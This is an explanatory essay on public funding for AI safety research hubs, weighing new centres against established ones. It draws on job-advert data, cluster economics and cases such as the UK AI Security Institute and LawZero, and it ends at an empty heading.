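# Public funding for AI safety research hubs: founding new centres or strengthening established ones

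## What an AI safety research hub is and what governments can choose between

AI safety research studies how advanced AI systems could do serious harm, through misuse, malfunction or a loss of human control, and how to prevent it. It includes technical work, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, and work on the laws and institutions that should govern them. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) traces the first public AI safety institutes to the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in 2023, after which the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada each set one up. Governments with money for this research can spend it where researchers already work, use it to start research somewhere else, or fund good people and projects regardless of location.

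A research hub is a place where enough researchers in one field work near each other to share staff, ideas and facilities. A centre is a single organisation with a director and a payroll. A government can found a centre itself, but a hub also depends on other people's decisions, such as whether researchers move there and whether a second employer opens an office. An institute in a city with no other employer in the field is a centre without a hub. The San Francisco Bay Area is a hub with many organisations and no central one. There is no agreed number of researchers that makes a hub, so the line between a small hub and a large centre is unclear.

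Economists have studied hubs mostly in industry. They call a local concentration of organisations in one activity a "cluster", and public spending meant to create, expand or improve clusters "cluster policy".

### Where the researchers work

The largest group of AI safety researchers is in the Bay Area. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, and Berkeley has a strong university and Constellation, a shared office for people and organisations in the field. London comes next, with Google DeepMind, a shared office called the London Initiative for Safe AI, and the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI safety research body, which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Researchers in Oxford mostly work at or around the university. Those in Washington mostly work on policy, though the US federal AI evaluation centre is also in the area. The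 Commerce Department founded it as the US AI Safety Institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Smaller groups work in Boston, Toronto, Montréal, Singapore and Cambridge in England.

There are almost no counts of AI safety jobs by city. In *Alignment related jobs outside of London SF*, a forum thread from 2024 or earlier, one commenter filtered the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, by location. Of 112 adverts for work on AI safety and policy, 61 (54 per cent) were for San Francisco, 16 (14 per cent) for London and 35 for everywhere else, including remote work. Adverts measure hiring rather than existing staff, and a single employer hiring quickly can shift the shares.

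*What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* uses a larger set of adverts from the same board, covering March 2023 to March 2026. It gives no cities but finds 386 adverts from public institutions, 215 of them from the UK AI Security Institute. Most of the 386 were for posts in the United States and Britain, with a few in Singapore, Australia and the EU. The figures are approximate because some adverts may have appeared twice and others may have covered several posts. Even so, one employer accounted for more than half of the public sector's advertised demand, which is a high share given how many governments have announced institutes.

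The usual figure for the size of the whole field comes from *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. It estimates that the field had about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in policy and other non-technical work in 2025, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The post lists the organisations its author knew of and estimates the size of each from team pages, public profiles and published work. Readers then named organisations missing from the list. Large companies are probably the worst gap, since outsiders cannot see which employees work on safety. The columnist Parmy Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that the AI companies' safety staff might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026) describes a project for MATS, a research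 training programme, in which a researcher spent several weeks of spring 2026 estimating the headcount and spending of every organisation in the field. The researcher expects MATS to publish the results.

Counting papers instead of people highlights different places. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, counts English-language articles from 2019 to 2024 by the country of their authors' organisations. In ETO's *AI safety*, the United States has 11,829 articles, 21 per cent of the world's total. China has 6,772, Germany 2,588, Britain 2,471, India 2,327 and Canada 1,486. Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh has the most of any organisation, with 646, followed by Tsinghua University in Beijing with 588. The top ten includes the Technical University of Munich but no British organisation. Yet lists of AI safety hubs almost always include London,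 which is second only to San Francisco in the job adverts, and seldom include Pittsburgh, Beijing or Munich. Nature's *A global capital for AI safety is emerging* (2026) also credits Britain with growing influence in the field.

Most of this gap probably comes from how AI safety is defined. If 11,829 articles are 21 per cent of the total, the total is around 56,000, too many for some 1,100 people to have written in six years. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* lists algorithmic fairness, gender bias and explainable machine learning among the field's notable themes. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, instead treat the main fairness conference as a source for AI ethics, a neighbouring field that they separate from AI safety. Because AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, they started from an earlier collection of papers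 and added work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including preprints, for a total of 1,780 safety papers. They wanted a representative set, not a complete one, but a thirtyfold difference is too large to attribute to sampling alone.

The definition a ministry picks can determine whether it has a hub at all. A German official who reads ETO's tables might conclude that Munich, whose technical university contributed to 340 of the articles, is an established hub that deserves strengthening. An official who counts only people working full time on the risks of the most advanced systems would probably find far fewer researchers there, and would see the same grant as founding something new. The narrow definition is closer to what the public institutes do. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, works on testing advanced models, safeguarding against their misuse and keeping them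 under human control.

### Two choices inside "new or established"

The phrase "a new hub" can mean a new organisation or a place that is new to the field. These are separate decisions, because a government can fund a new organisation in a place that already has AI safety researchers, or an existing organisation in a place that has none.

More money for the UK AI Security Institute would be the clearest example of strengthening an established centre. The institute is a research organisation inside a government department, with over 100 technical staff, including senior people who came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The London hub around it is also established.

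LawZero began as a new organisation and now plans to expand abroad as an existing one. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched it as a non-profit in June 2025 to build AI systems that are safe by design. According to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, it grew out of Mila, the Québec AI institute in Montréal that Bengio also founded, and many of its researchers have ties to Mila. It was therefore a new organisation in a place that already had people to staff it, as a new laboratory at Oxford would be. In September 2026 LawZero (2026) announced joint funding from Canada and Germany and said it would open an office in Berlin, which would take an existing organisation to a place where few people work on AI safety.

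Segun and colleagues propose a new African AI Safety Institute. They find that Africa has teams that respond to computer security incidents but no dedicated centre for AI safety research and policy.

| | The place already has AI safety researchers | The place has few or none |
|---|---|---|
| **The organisation exists** | More money for the UK AI Security Institute | LawZero's planned Berlin office |
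| **The organisation is new** | LawZero at its launch in Montréal; a new laboratory at Oxford | The proposed African AI Safety Institute |

The table's categories are approximate, the columns more so than the rows. It is usually clear whether an organisation exists, but whether a place counts as established depends on the field. Montréal had a large machine learning community well before it had more than a small one in AI safety, and a new organisation can recruit from the larger community if people there are willing to change subject. Berlin also has universities and technology companies to draw on. A government that funds a city with strong computer science and no safety research takes a smaller risk than one that funds a city with neither, though both cities would fall in the right-hand column.

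Governments also decide to create an organisation and choose its site at different times. Germany formally decided on 8 June 2026 to establish an AI Safety and Security Institute. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) discusses where to put it separately from its scope and legal form. Germany's decision makes the institute a new organisation, but the choice of site determines whether it belongs in the left or right column.

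A newly announced institute is also not yet a working research group. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern advanced AI and found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical safety and evaluation. The assessment relies on public information and is not meant as a ranking. Even so, its findings are consistent with the idea that setting up an office is easier than finding people who can test a model.

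### What the money can buy, and whether it can be aimed

Core funding pays an organisation's salaries and running costs without requiring a new application for each study. The UK AI Security Institute receives it as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Because staff need a place to work, core funding is the most direct way to put money into a particular location, but it is also the hardest to withdraw if the location proves a poor choice.

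With a competitive centre grant, the funder invites universities or groups of organisations to bid for several years of funding to create or enlarge a centre. The rules of the competition affect where the money goes. Established institutions have an advantage when anyone may apply and proposals are judged only on scientific strength. The funder can also reserve the grant for a particular region, which settles the location in advance.

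Project grants go to a named team for a defined piece of work. The Alignment Project, through which the AI Security Institute and its partners fund outside researchers, welcomed its first grantees in February 2026, when its total funding reached £27 million. Such grants normally follow the applicant, so a funder who wants the work done in a particular place has to make that a condition. Fellowships pay a person, often a student or someone changing career, and add to a particular city's research community if the contract requires the fellow to work at an institute there. Without that requirement, fellows tend to go where the good supervisors are, which can strengthen an established hub even if the government didn't intend to.

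Computing access differs from the other options because the people who use it can work from another continent. Experiments on large AI models need great numbers of specialised chips, and a government can buy the machines or pay for time on them. LawZero's funding includes a dedicated computing facility in Canada, built with the Canadian companies Hypertec and 5C, and LawZero expects the arrangement to keep expertise as well as infrastructure in the country. The infrastructure is reasonably certain to stay, but the expertise will stay only if LawZero's researchers do, or if Canada requires the people who use the machines to work there.

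### How to tell whether the money did anything

A funded hub can grow without the policy succeeding. Three ideas from the evaluation of public spending explain why. To distinguish them, suppose a ministry pays for 20 research posts at a centre.

Additionality is the research that would not have happened without the public money. If a charitable foundation would otherwise have paid for eight of the 20 posts, the ministry has added 12. But if the foundation spends that money on other safety research instead, the eight posts are added elsewhere, and an evaluator who looks only at the centre will miss them.

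Displacement occurs when a gain in one place comes from a loss in another. Suppose five of the 12 added researchers left safety jobs in other cities, and their old employers cannot replace them. The centre then has 12 more researchers, but the field has only seven more. How much this matters to the ministry depends on whether it counts gains to its own country or to the whole field. If a safety researcher moves from Berkeley to Berlin, Germany gains a researcher, but the field gains only whatever that person does better in Berlin. If someone joins from another line of work, both gain a researcher. Displacement is a practical concern in a field of perhaps 1,100 people, especially for senior posts. It is also hard to measure. For the UK AI Security Institute's recruits from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, for example, one would have to know what each of them worked on before and who took over the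 job.

Selection bias is the error of crediting a programme with success that its winners would have had anyway. Judges give grants to strong applicants, and strong applicants tend to grow. Evaluators can correct for this by comparing the winners with similar applicants or places that did not get the money. The best comparison is often with applicants just below the cut-off, because little separates them from the winners except the grant. Suppose the winning centres went from 40 papers a year to 60, and the near misses from 38 to 52. The near misses gained 14 without the grant, so the better estimate of its effect is six papers a year rather than 20, provided that the two groups would otherwise have grown by the same amount.

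The bias can run the other way, because governments sometimes choose a place that is struggling. Comparing it with thriving cities will then make a useful programme look like a failure. Displacement can also distort the comparison. If the winners hire researchers away from applicants that narrowly missed out, those applicants publish less because of the programme, and the gap between the groups overstates what the money achieved.

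Measuring the effect of a hub this way requires a fair number of funded and unfunded sites to compare. Public AI safety funding offers few, because a country typically founds one national institute and has no unsuccessful candidate to compare it with. Most of the measured evidence on hubs comes from research on industrial clusters and older sciences, which has had far more sites of both kinds.

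## The case for strengthening established hubs

By 2000 Michael Porter of Harvard Business School, the best-known advocate of cluster policy, was explicitly advising governments to reinforce established and emerging clusters rather than try to create entirely new ones. He reasoned that clusters grow where a place already has some advantage, and that most grow without government help. Before a government put effort into developing a cluster, he wanted at least the seeds of one to exist and to have survived a market test.

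Two years earlier, Porter (1998) had used looser wording in *Location, Clusters, and the New Microeconomics*. He gave government a role in "facilitating the upgrading of clusters", by which he meant removing whatever holds back their productivity. He even advised companies that had set up in isolated places to build clusters around themselves by trying to attract suppliers and encouraging local institutions to invest.

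Porter (2007), in *Clusters and Economic Policy*, argues that governments should help every cluster in a location rather than choose among them. He says cluster policy does not imply large capital investments or bigger programme budgets, and has in mind things that many organisations use, such as university research centres, college courses and testing facilities. His argument therefore does not go as far as supporting more money for one strong hub. The research institution Brookings (2006) similarly recommends working with groups of firms instead of single ones, and building on a region's own strengths instead of copying other regions. A British official who followed this advice would look for obstacles shared by London, Oxford and Cambridge, and might or might not conclude that the UK AI Security Institute needs a larger budget.

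A market test is hard to define in a field with few paying customers, but the nearest equivalent is probably whether researchers and private donors chose a place before the government did. A city that only a ministry has shown interest in would fail. London passes because Google DeepMind was there first. Montréal arguably passes as an emerging hub because it had a large machine learning community, and Porter expected advanced activities to grow where a simpler base in the same field already exists.

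### Sharing, matching and learning

The case for building on existing hubs rests on what people gain from working near others in their field. *Micro-Foundations of Urban Agglomeration Economies* (Duranton and Puga, 2003) groups these agglomeration benefits by whether they arise through sharing, matching or learning.

Researchers in a hub can share facilities that nobody can buy in small pieces. Duranton and Puga give the example of an ice rink, which a thousand people can share, though nobody can build a thousandth of a rink for a single skater. The cost per user falls as more people join, until the rink gets crowded or the newcomers live too far away. In AI safety, the same applies to shared offices, such as Constellation in Berkeley, and to computing facilities. If a facility costs £2 million a year to run however many people use it, the cost per researcher is £100,000 with 20 researchers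 and £20,000 with 100. Computing is the weaker example, though, because remote users can split the bill without living in the same city, whereas people have to be there in person to use an office or a secure room.

Organisations in a hub also share suppliers. A business that does nothing but build test tasks for AI models has fixed costs, so it needs several customers, and a larger hub can support more such businesses. In Duranton and Puga's model, output therefore grows faster than the workforce:

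Y = L^(1+ε)

Here Y is output, L is the number of workers, and ε is above zero and measures how much producers gain from a wider choice of suppliers. Output per worker is L^ε. If ε were 0.05, a value chosen only for illustration, each person in a hub of 400 would produce about 16 per cent more than each person in a hub of 20, before counting higher rents. The gain depends on suppliers being local, but much of what AI safety organisations buy, including test tasks, can be delivered over the internet.

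Matching means people finding suitable jobs and employers finding suitable people. In one model that Duranton and Puga describe, a jobseeker applies for every vacancy at once. If each vacancy has a probability ψ of being unsuitable, the chance that all V vacancies are unsuitable is ψ^V. For a specialist with ψ = 0.9, that chance is 59 per cent with five vacancies and 12 per cent with 20. People with more options can also be choosier, which improves their matches. AI safety has many narrow specialisms, so ψ is probably high and the number of employers within reach matters a lot.

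The number of employers also affects which skills people are willing to learn. A researcher in a city with one employer may spend two years mastering a narrow skill and then have to accept whatever that employer offers. In Duranton and Puga's model, workers foresee this and don't learn the skill. When two employers locate in the same place, they have to compete for skilled staff, so the skill is worth learning. But if the employers must invest first, competition for staff reduces their return and they invest less.

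People often learn face to face, and Duranton and Puga note that economists had modelled learning less than sharing or matching. In AI safety, the clearest example is supervision. A senior researcher can tell a newcomer that someone tried the same experiment two years ago and it failed, which is seldom published. Supervisors are scarce. The field nearly tripled in size between 2022 and 2025, so roughly two-thirds of its people probably had at most about three years' experience. Most potential supervisors already work in the established hubs. Some supervision works by video call, so this supports being near a supervisor some of the time, but perhaps not moving every newcomer to Berkeley or London.

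### Why these benefits could justify a subsidy

A hub's large benefits justify public money only if the people who create them don't receive their full value. Duranton (2011), in *California Dreamin'*, explains why they often don't. A specialist supplier makes a hub more useful to everyone there but may not be able to charge for that. An employer that posts vacancies makes it safer for jobseekers to live nearby, but gets nothing from those who take jobs elsewhere. Workers pass on knowledge without payment. Suppose a laboratory spends £60,000 training a researcher who leaves after a year for a nearby organisation. That organisation gets the skill for nothing, and the laboratory, expecting this to happen again, trains fewer people than the hub could use. Porter likewise argues that, without public policy, organisations will spend too little on specialised skills, scientific knowledge and infrastructure.

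This argument alone does not favour large hubs over small ones. In the model above, one more worker adds (1+ε)L^ε to total output but earns only L^ε. The difference is a fraction ε of the worker's pay in a hub of any size, so the theory supports roughly the same subsidy rate in a hub of 20 as in a hub of 400. The large hub's advantage is that the same person produces more there.

Duranton thinks the case for cluster policy is weak. He objects to Porter's argument because low competitiveness is a symptom and Porter never shows how a policy would improve on what organisations do when left alone. The right remedy depends on which benefit organisations provide without being paid for it. If the fear of losing staff discourages training, a government can pay for training, but that won't fix a shortage of shared offices. Some newcomers earn more than they add because they take business from others,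 and subsidising them makes things worse. Duranton also judges the measured gains in earnings and productivity from clustering to be small.

Duranton also criticises Porter for leaving out the land market, since landowners might collect whatever a cluster gains. AI safety is too small a field to raise rents in London or San Francisco, but other industries have already raised them. AI safety employers there have to pay salaries that cover those rents, so a grant of a given size funds fewer researchers. The established hub is better value only if the gain in output per person exceeds that extra cost.

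### Track record and speed

A second argument is that the funder can learn more about an established centre than about a proposed one. Other researchers can judge the established centre's published work, and the funder can find out whether its good people stay and whether it spent its last grant on what it promised, while a proposed centre has a plan and perhaps a director. Porter's market test similarly lets officials rely on choices that other people made with their own money or careers.

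Funders can easily read too much into a track record, though. An excellent group of 30 may depend on two people who read every draft, and they couldn't do that for a group of 100. Past success may also be due to people who have since left, or to a generous private donor. And a funder who insists on a track record will keep choosing the same few organisations, since nobody else gets the chance to build one. The argument from track records is most persuasive for modest expansions of work that a centre already does well, and weaker for larger grants or newer tasks.

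The argument from speed is more specific to AI. The abilities of AI models change within months, so a study of how to test or control them can be out of date before a new institute opens. An existing team already has a payroll, offices and people who can judge candidates, so it can advertise posts as soon as the money arrives. A new institute first needs a legal form, a site and a director.

The delay means much less research gets done, even if the new institute's work is eventually just as good. Suppose an existing centre takes six months to add 30 researchers and a new one takes two years, with both hiring at a steady pace. By the end of the second year, the existing centre's recruits have done about 52 researcher-years of work and the new centre's have done 30. The difference is smaller if the new institute starts by taking over an existing group. LawZero did something close to that when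 it grew out of Mila in Montréal, which suggests that established centres grow faster partly because they are near trained people. A new organisation can have the same advantage if it opens in the right city.

### What people in the Bay Area said about leaving

In 2020 some members of the Berkeley hub considered moving it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, was looking at the Toronto area and rural New Hampshire. The rationalist community, a social network that shares an interest in reasoning and overlaps heavily with AI safety, was also considering whether to stay in Berkeley, now that the pandemic had made people less tied to offices. A MIRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, summarised both discussions in *Location Discussion Takeaways* and recommended staying.

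Several of the reasons fit the economists' scheme. The employee and a colleague, Habryka, had each worked at four organisations in the network, and the employee thought this was possible only because so many like-minded people lived in the area. Habryka said he probably would not have started the new version of LessWrong, the community's forum, without a friend he knew socially. At least one of the two had first come to the Bay because of MIRI and a sister organisation. Adam Scholl, another participant, pointed out that the region's well-paid jobs, especially for programmers, let people leave an employer without leaving their city and friends. People at a remote site with one employer could not do that.

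The employee estimated that at least 400 rationalists lived in the Bay Area. The employee and some housemates went through everyone they knew in the community and could think of only five who might follow MIRI to rural New Hampshire. An isolated area would have had few suitable jobs and few people to befriend or date. The employee also worried that many Americans would not get visas to move to Toronto. The employee favoured Boston if the community had to leave California, and Oxford if it had to leave the United States. Oxford already had a university and researchers working on the same risks.

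The recommendation is more credible because the employee disliked living in the Bay Area and would have moved everyone to Oxford if it could be done by magic. But it came from a debate among people who had already chosen Berkeley, about a community in which many members did not do AI safety research, and nobody measured research output. The count of five was a guess about other people's plans for a rural site, and more might have followed MIRI to a large city. The employee also conceded that local groups elsewhere might have been stronger without the "Berkeley brain drain", and wanted the community to pay more attention to secondary hubs such as Prague. The debate is decent evidence that an established hub is hard to move, but weaker evidence that the hub would do much more with extra public money.

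### Higher pay instead of more researchers

Extra money for a hub may raise salaries without adding many people. Most spending on research and development goes on pay, as Goolsbee (1998) notes in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* The number of scientists responds little to higher pay, so when a government spends more, employers bid against each other for the same people. Using American survey data on wages, he found that federal research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that the usual estimates of what such spending achieves may be 30 to 50 per cent too high. According to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, a journalist's account of the study, mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, saw no such rise. This makes it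 less likely that engineers' pay was rising in all fields.

In an extreme case, rising pay could cancel out a grant entirely. Suppose a hub has 200 researchers and cannot recruit more, and two employers each spend £10 million a year on 100 of them, at £100,000 a head. The government gives one employer another £2 million. Pay rises to £110,000, the funded employer now has 109 researchers, and the other can afford only 91. The funded employer would report growth of 9 per cent, but the hub would still have 200 researchers. Goolsbee similarly argues that public money raises private firms' wage bills even if they receive none of it, and so crowds out some of their research.

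The supply of AI safety researchers is not fixed. The field has grown fast because people can move into it from machine learning and other subjects. But nobody can produce more senior researchers within a year or two, so hiring them with public money will often displace them from other work. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand*, argues that research subsidies need a response from the supply of scientists, and favours programmes that train more of them. This gives supporters of established hubs a fairly good reply, because those hubs have most of the supervisors, but it means they should ask for more training places rather than more senior posts. The shortage is at least as serious for a new hub, which has to recruit from the same pool and may need to pay people extra to relocate.

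### Money the hubs might have found elsewhere

Strong centres attract other funders, so a public grant to one may replace private money. ITIF, a Washington think tank that argues for more public research spending, cites two reviews against this concern in *Five Free Market Myths About Increasing Federal Research Funding* (2021). Cockburn and Henderson, writing about the life sciences, knew of no systematic quantitative study that had found a negative effect of public science. A World Bank working paper found that government funding significantly increases investment in research and development. ITIF adds that public support for a line of research can persuade firms to invest more of their own money.

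These findings make it unlikely that public research money is generally wasted, but they don't show whether a grant to an established hub would be. A grant can raise total spending and still pay for some work that would have gone ahead anyway, and an average over all recipients may not apply to the best-connected ones. The objection also applies more to some centres than to others. Charitable donors are unlikely to pay the core costs of a unit inside a British ministry, so most of the UK AI Security Institute's work probably depends on public money. A well-known non-profit in Berkeley can approach private donors, so a ministry that wants to fund it should first ask what the non-profit would do if its application failed.

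## The case for founding new hubs

The economics that favours large hubs can also justify new ones, because a hub can grow past the size that suits the people in it. Duranton, who considers the case for cluster policy weak, shows how in a simple model. He assumes that as a cluster grows, each worker produces more through sharing, matching and learning, but costs also rise because more people compete for a fixed amount of land. Growth at first adds more to each worker's output than to their costs, but eventually adds less. What a worker has left after costs, which Duranton calls the net return, therefore rises with the cluster's size, peaks and then falls.

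### Why nobody leaves a crowded hub alone

Some invented numbers illustrate the logic, though they estimate nothing about AI safety. Suppose that in a hub of N researchers:

output per researcher = 100 × N^0.05

cost per researcher = 0.02 × N

The net return is the difference between the two, and it peaks when the hub has about 334 researchers.

| Arrangement | Output per researcher | Cost per researcher | Net return |
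|---|---|---|---|
| 600 researchers in one hub | 137.7 | 12.0 | 125.7 |
| 600 researchers in two hubs of 300 | 133.0 | 6.0 | 127.0 |
| One researcher who moves alone | 100.0 | 0.02 | 100.0 |
| 200 researchers in one hub | 130.3 | 4.0 | 126.3 |
| 200 researchers in two hubs of 100 | 125.9 | 2.0 | 123.9 |

A hub of 600 is well past the peak. If half its members moved to a second city, all 600 would be about 1 per cent better off. But the first person to move would lose about a fifth, because they would have no colleagues or alternative employers nearby. This is a coordination failure, because people would gain only if many of them moved together. Duranton concludes that, without a policy, each activity ends up in too few clusters, which are too big. If that were the only problem, existing clusters should restrict their size and empty places should develop new ones. He notes that this contradicts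 most supporters of cluster policy, who tend to assume that bigger is better.

A government could help by moving a group together, but the group has to be large. In the example, about 160 people must move at once to do as well in the new city as they did in the hub of 600. An institute that opened with 50 staff would give them a net return of only 120.6, so anyone who could go back would gain by doing so, and each departure would lower the return for those who stayed. Above about 160 people, the new hub attracts others without further help. In the model, one large move therefore works better than a small pilot, which is a problem for a ministry that wants to try the idea cheaply first.

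The benefit of a second hub also depends on the size of the field. In the example, splitting only 200 researchers between two cities leaves each about 2 per cent worse off. Splitting becomes worthwhile at about 460 researchers, or about 960 if costs rise half as fast. Nobody has measured either curve for AI safety, so a government can't use the theory to judge whether the field is big enough for another hub.

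Duranton's model also counts against simply strengthening an established hub. Suppose a government pays for training that employers there neglect, and the hub becomes more productive. More people then move in until higher costs cancel the gain. The hub ends up with more researchers and more output, but each researcher is no better off than before. This result depends on Duranton's assumption that workers move freely in response to small differences in pay.

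### Whether AI safety hubs are crowded in this way

Costs in the model rise because the cluster's members bid up the price of land. London and San Francisco have too few AI safety researchers for this to happen. If half of London's safety researchers left, the rest would pay the same rent and have fewer colleagues.

This changes which option does best in the model. If the output formula stays the same but a researcher costs 12 in the expensive city and 5 in a cheaper one, regardless of hub size, then six hundred researchers in the expensive city have a net return of 125.7 each. If half of them move, the movers get 128.0 and those who stay get 121.0, an average of 124.5. If all of them move, everyone gets 132.7. High rents caused by other industries are therefore a better reason to relocate a whole hub than to divide it. The discussion among Berkeley's rationalists in 2020 suggests that a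 complete relocation would be hard.

An AI safety hub could still become crowded in its own ways, if newcomers arrive faster than senior people who can supervise them or if employers bid up each other's salaries. But a second hub would relieve a shortage of supervisors only if it recruited some whom the first hub could not. The theoretical case for new hubs is sound, but it depends on a kind of crowding that nobody has shown to exist in AI safety.

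Others besides governments could also organise a move. Duranton mentions large profit-seeking developers as an alternative, though he says most countries have none. In AI safety, a large charitable donor or employer could do something similar, because either could bring a few dozen people to a city at once.

### People who would not join an existing hub

Within AI safety, supporters of new hubs mostly start from a different problem, which is that many capable people outside the field cannot move to where the jobs are. A graduate can take a job in Berkeley fairly easily, but a 45-year-old security engineer in Seattle may have a house, a spouse with a career and children at school. Many AI safety employers require or strongly prefer relocation, so that engineer may never apply. Others cannot afford to move, or lack a passport that would let them stay. Without a small local hub, people in these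 situations would often do no safety research at all.

People with strong local ties also make a small hub more stable than Duranton's model implies. The group of 50 in the example breaks up because its members can return to a better place, but people with such ties are less likely to leave.

There are signs of interest in recruiting people at this stage of their careers. *building the field of ai safety*, an index of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists an August 2026 announcement of a workshop for experienced professionals moving into AI safety. A workshop may persuade someone to make the move, but they still need a job within reach.

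Potential founders can have the same difficulty. Someone with a good idea for an organisation may be unable to move to a place where others take the work seriously and might join it. *There should be more AI safety orgs* (mariushobbhahn, 2023), a forum post, argued that the field had a lot of unused talent and that existing organisations were not growing fast enough to absorb it. Its author had recently founded an AI safety organisation and admitted to being biased. The argument supports new organisations more directly than new hubs, since a founder could act on it by opening another laboratory in London. The post is also three years old, and the field has grown a great deal since.

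The most detailed recent proposal, CalEA's August 2026 forum post *AI Safety Hub Free Agency*, suggests sending experienced founders to cities without an AI safety community. Each founder would stay for three to six months, bring money and a written guide, and work with a local person who would run the hub from the start on a competitive local salary. The founder would then move to the next city and advise the previous hub remotely. CalEA's leading candidate cities are Seoul, Kyiv and Jakarta.

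CalEA founded a hub in Lisbon this way and found that interested people already lived in Portugal but had nowhere to go. Singapore's hub also had a founder from abroad. These two launches make the method plausible, but they don't show how often it fails. CalEA would consider the plan worthwhile if half the hubs survived.

"Hub" means something smaller here than it does in the economics literature. CalEA's targets for each city include a fellowship with at least ten graduates and events with at least ten regular visitors. Supporters often have in mind a shared office for local students, remote employees and new organisations. A hub of this size could be a cheap way to bring people into the field, but at least at first it would not give a city enough researchers to share specialised suppliers or choose between employers.

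One of the targets can work against local growth. CalEA wants at least five people from each city to get further fellowships or AI safety jobs. If all five take jobs in London, the hub meets the target but loses five of its best people. That could reasonably please a charity that cares about the whole field, but not a ministry that paid for the office to build national expertise.

The map of existing communities that CalEA used to find gaps also omits some government institutions. It shows no community in South Korea, though the country has a public AI safety institute. Seoul may have professional researchers for a new hub to build on, even if it lacks a meeting place for volunteers and students.

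### Different priorities and distance from the companies

New hubs might also keep researchers from settling on one direction too early, which is a risk when most of a field lives in one area, shares offices and meets at the same parties. Supporters of more hubs point out that AI safety people in Britain and the Bay Area already have somewhat different priorities, and they think the resulting debate improves the work on both sides.

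This is plausible, but a new location does not guarantee new ideas. Researchers in Lisbon read the same papers as those in Berkeley, and may depend on the same donors and learn from the same course materials. CalEA lists as a risk that a new hub might drift from the values of the field's core, but people who worry about groupthink want some drift. A funder has to decide whether a new hub should extend an existing research programme or develop its own, because that affects who should run it and how closely outsiders should supervise it.

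A related advantage of new hubs is that they can be located away from the AI companies. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes how safety work has moved from universities to AI companies and to non-profits that have more resources and can act faster. Researchers who live near the companies often have friends there and may hope to work there, which might make them slower to criticise a company's products or to study questions that it finds inconvenient. Researchers at a hub in another city could be less likely to go on to work for the companies they study.

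Distance alone is weak protection, though. A researcher in Prague whose salary comes from an AI company has more reason to be careful about criticising the industry than a civil servant in San Francisco with a permanent post. A hub can also be far from Silicon Valley and still close to a leading company, as in London, where Google DeepMind is based. Some research requires contact with the companies, for example to test a model before its release. They can grant that access remotely, but informal conversations with their engineers are harder to arrange from abroad. A government can do more to protect a hub's independence through secure funding and limits on staff moving to the companies than through its choice of city.

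### Countries that want their own expertise

Governments may want a local hub even if the same money would produce more research elsewhere. Segun and colleagues make this case for Africa. In the data they use, only 26.8 per cent of countries showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. Alongside the African AI Safety Institute, they propose an early warning system, tests of AI models in more than 25 African languages, and an annual African Union-level forum on AI safety and security. They want this work to reflect African priorities, and fear that the most influential countries' focus on technical risks will push economic and social harms off the international agenda.

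Outsiders could easily overlook some harms. During Kenya's 2022 elections, altered audio clips and automated social media accounts spread false stories that worsened ethnic tensions. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English might comply in another language, and a tester who doesn't speak that language could miss it. An institute in London could hire speakers of many languages, but would probably find it harder to judge which rumour might start violence in a particular town.

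Duranton's comparison is less useful here because his model measures everyone's output on a single scale. A government should compare output per person in Nairobi and London if both would do the same research, but a Nairobi institute with lower output per person could still be good value if it studied problems that nobody in London has taken up. Segun and colleagues also define AI safety broadly, to include environmental and economic harms. Their institute could therefore recruit from a wider group of researchers, and much of its work would differ from that of the UK AI Security Institute.

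Okolo and Raji (2026) discuss AI research generally in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, using "Global Majority" to mean marginalised countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania. They argue that researchers cluster in a few rich countries because companies there offer better pay and resources, and that each departure weakens the country left behind. They cite an estimate that 42 per cent of top-tier AI talent moves abroad. They propose that governments build up research capacity, which is a wider aim than founding an AI safety hub.

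The migration they describe is a reason to create good jobs at home, but it may continue once those jobs exist. If an institute trains ten people to a standard that San Francisco employers recognise, several may move there. The country could offer better pay or require a few years of work in return for training, though a government with little money can seldom match an AI company's salaries. Okolo and Raji also report that cities including Bangalore, Johannesburg, São Paulo and Lagos are emerging as AI centres. A safety institute in one of these cities could recruit locally, much as LawZero did in Montréal, and its staff could find other jobs without emigrating.

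A country that mainly wants independent advice may not need a hub. A team of 15 that can test a model and tell a minister whether a company's safety claims are credible might be enough, if its members keep in close touch with researchers abroad. The need for national expertise is therefore quite a strong reason for many countries to have a competent centre, but a weaker reason for each of them to try to build a hub like London's.

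A similar argument exists for regions within one country. *Jump-Starting America* (2019), by the economists Jonathan Gruber and Simon Johnson, proposes new research hubs for American science and technology in general, and *The Case for Growth Centers* (2019), by Robert Atkinson, Mark Muro and Jacob Whiton, makes a related proposal. Both would direct large amounts of federal research money to cities outside the few that already lead, and both look for cities that already have universities and skilled workers. But AI safety might bring only one employer to a city, whereas a programme covering all of science can bring many. If a self-sustaining hub needed 160 people, as in the invented example, the field's roughly 1,100 people could fill only six hubs.

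### The practical objections

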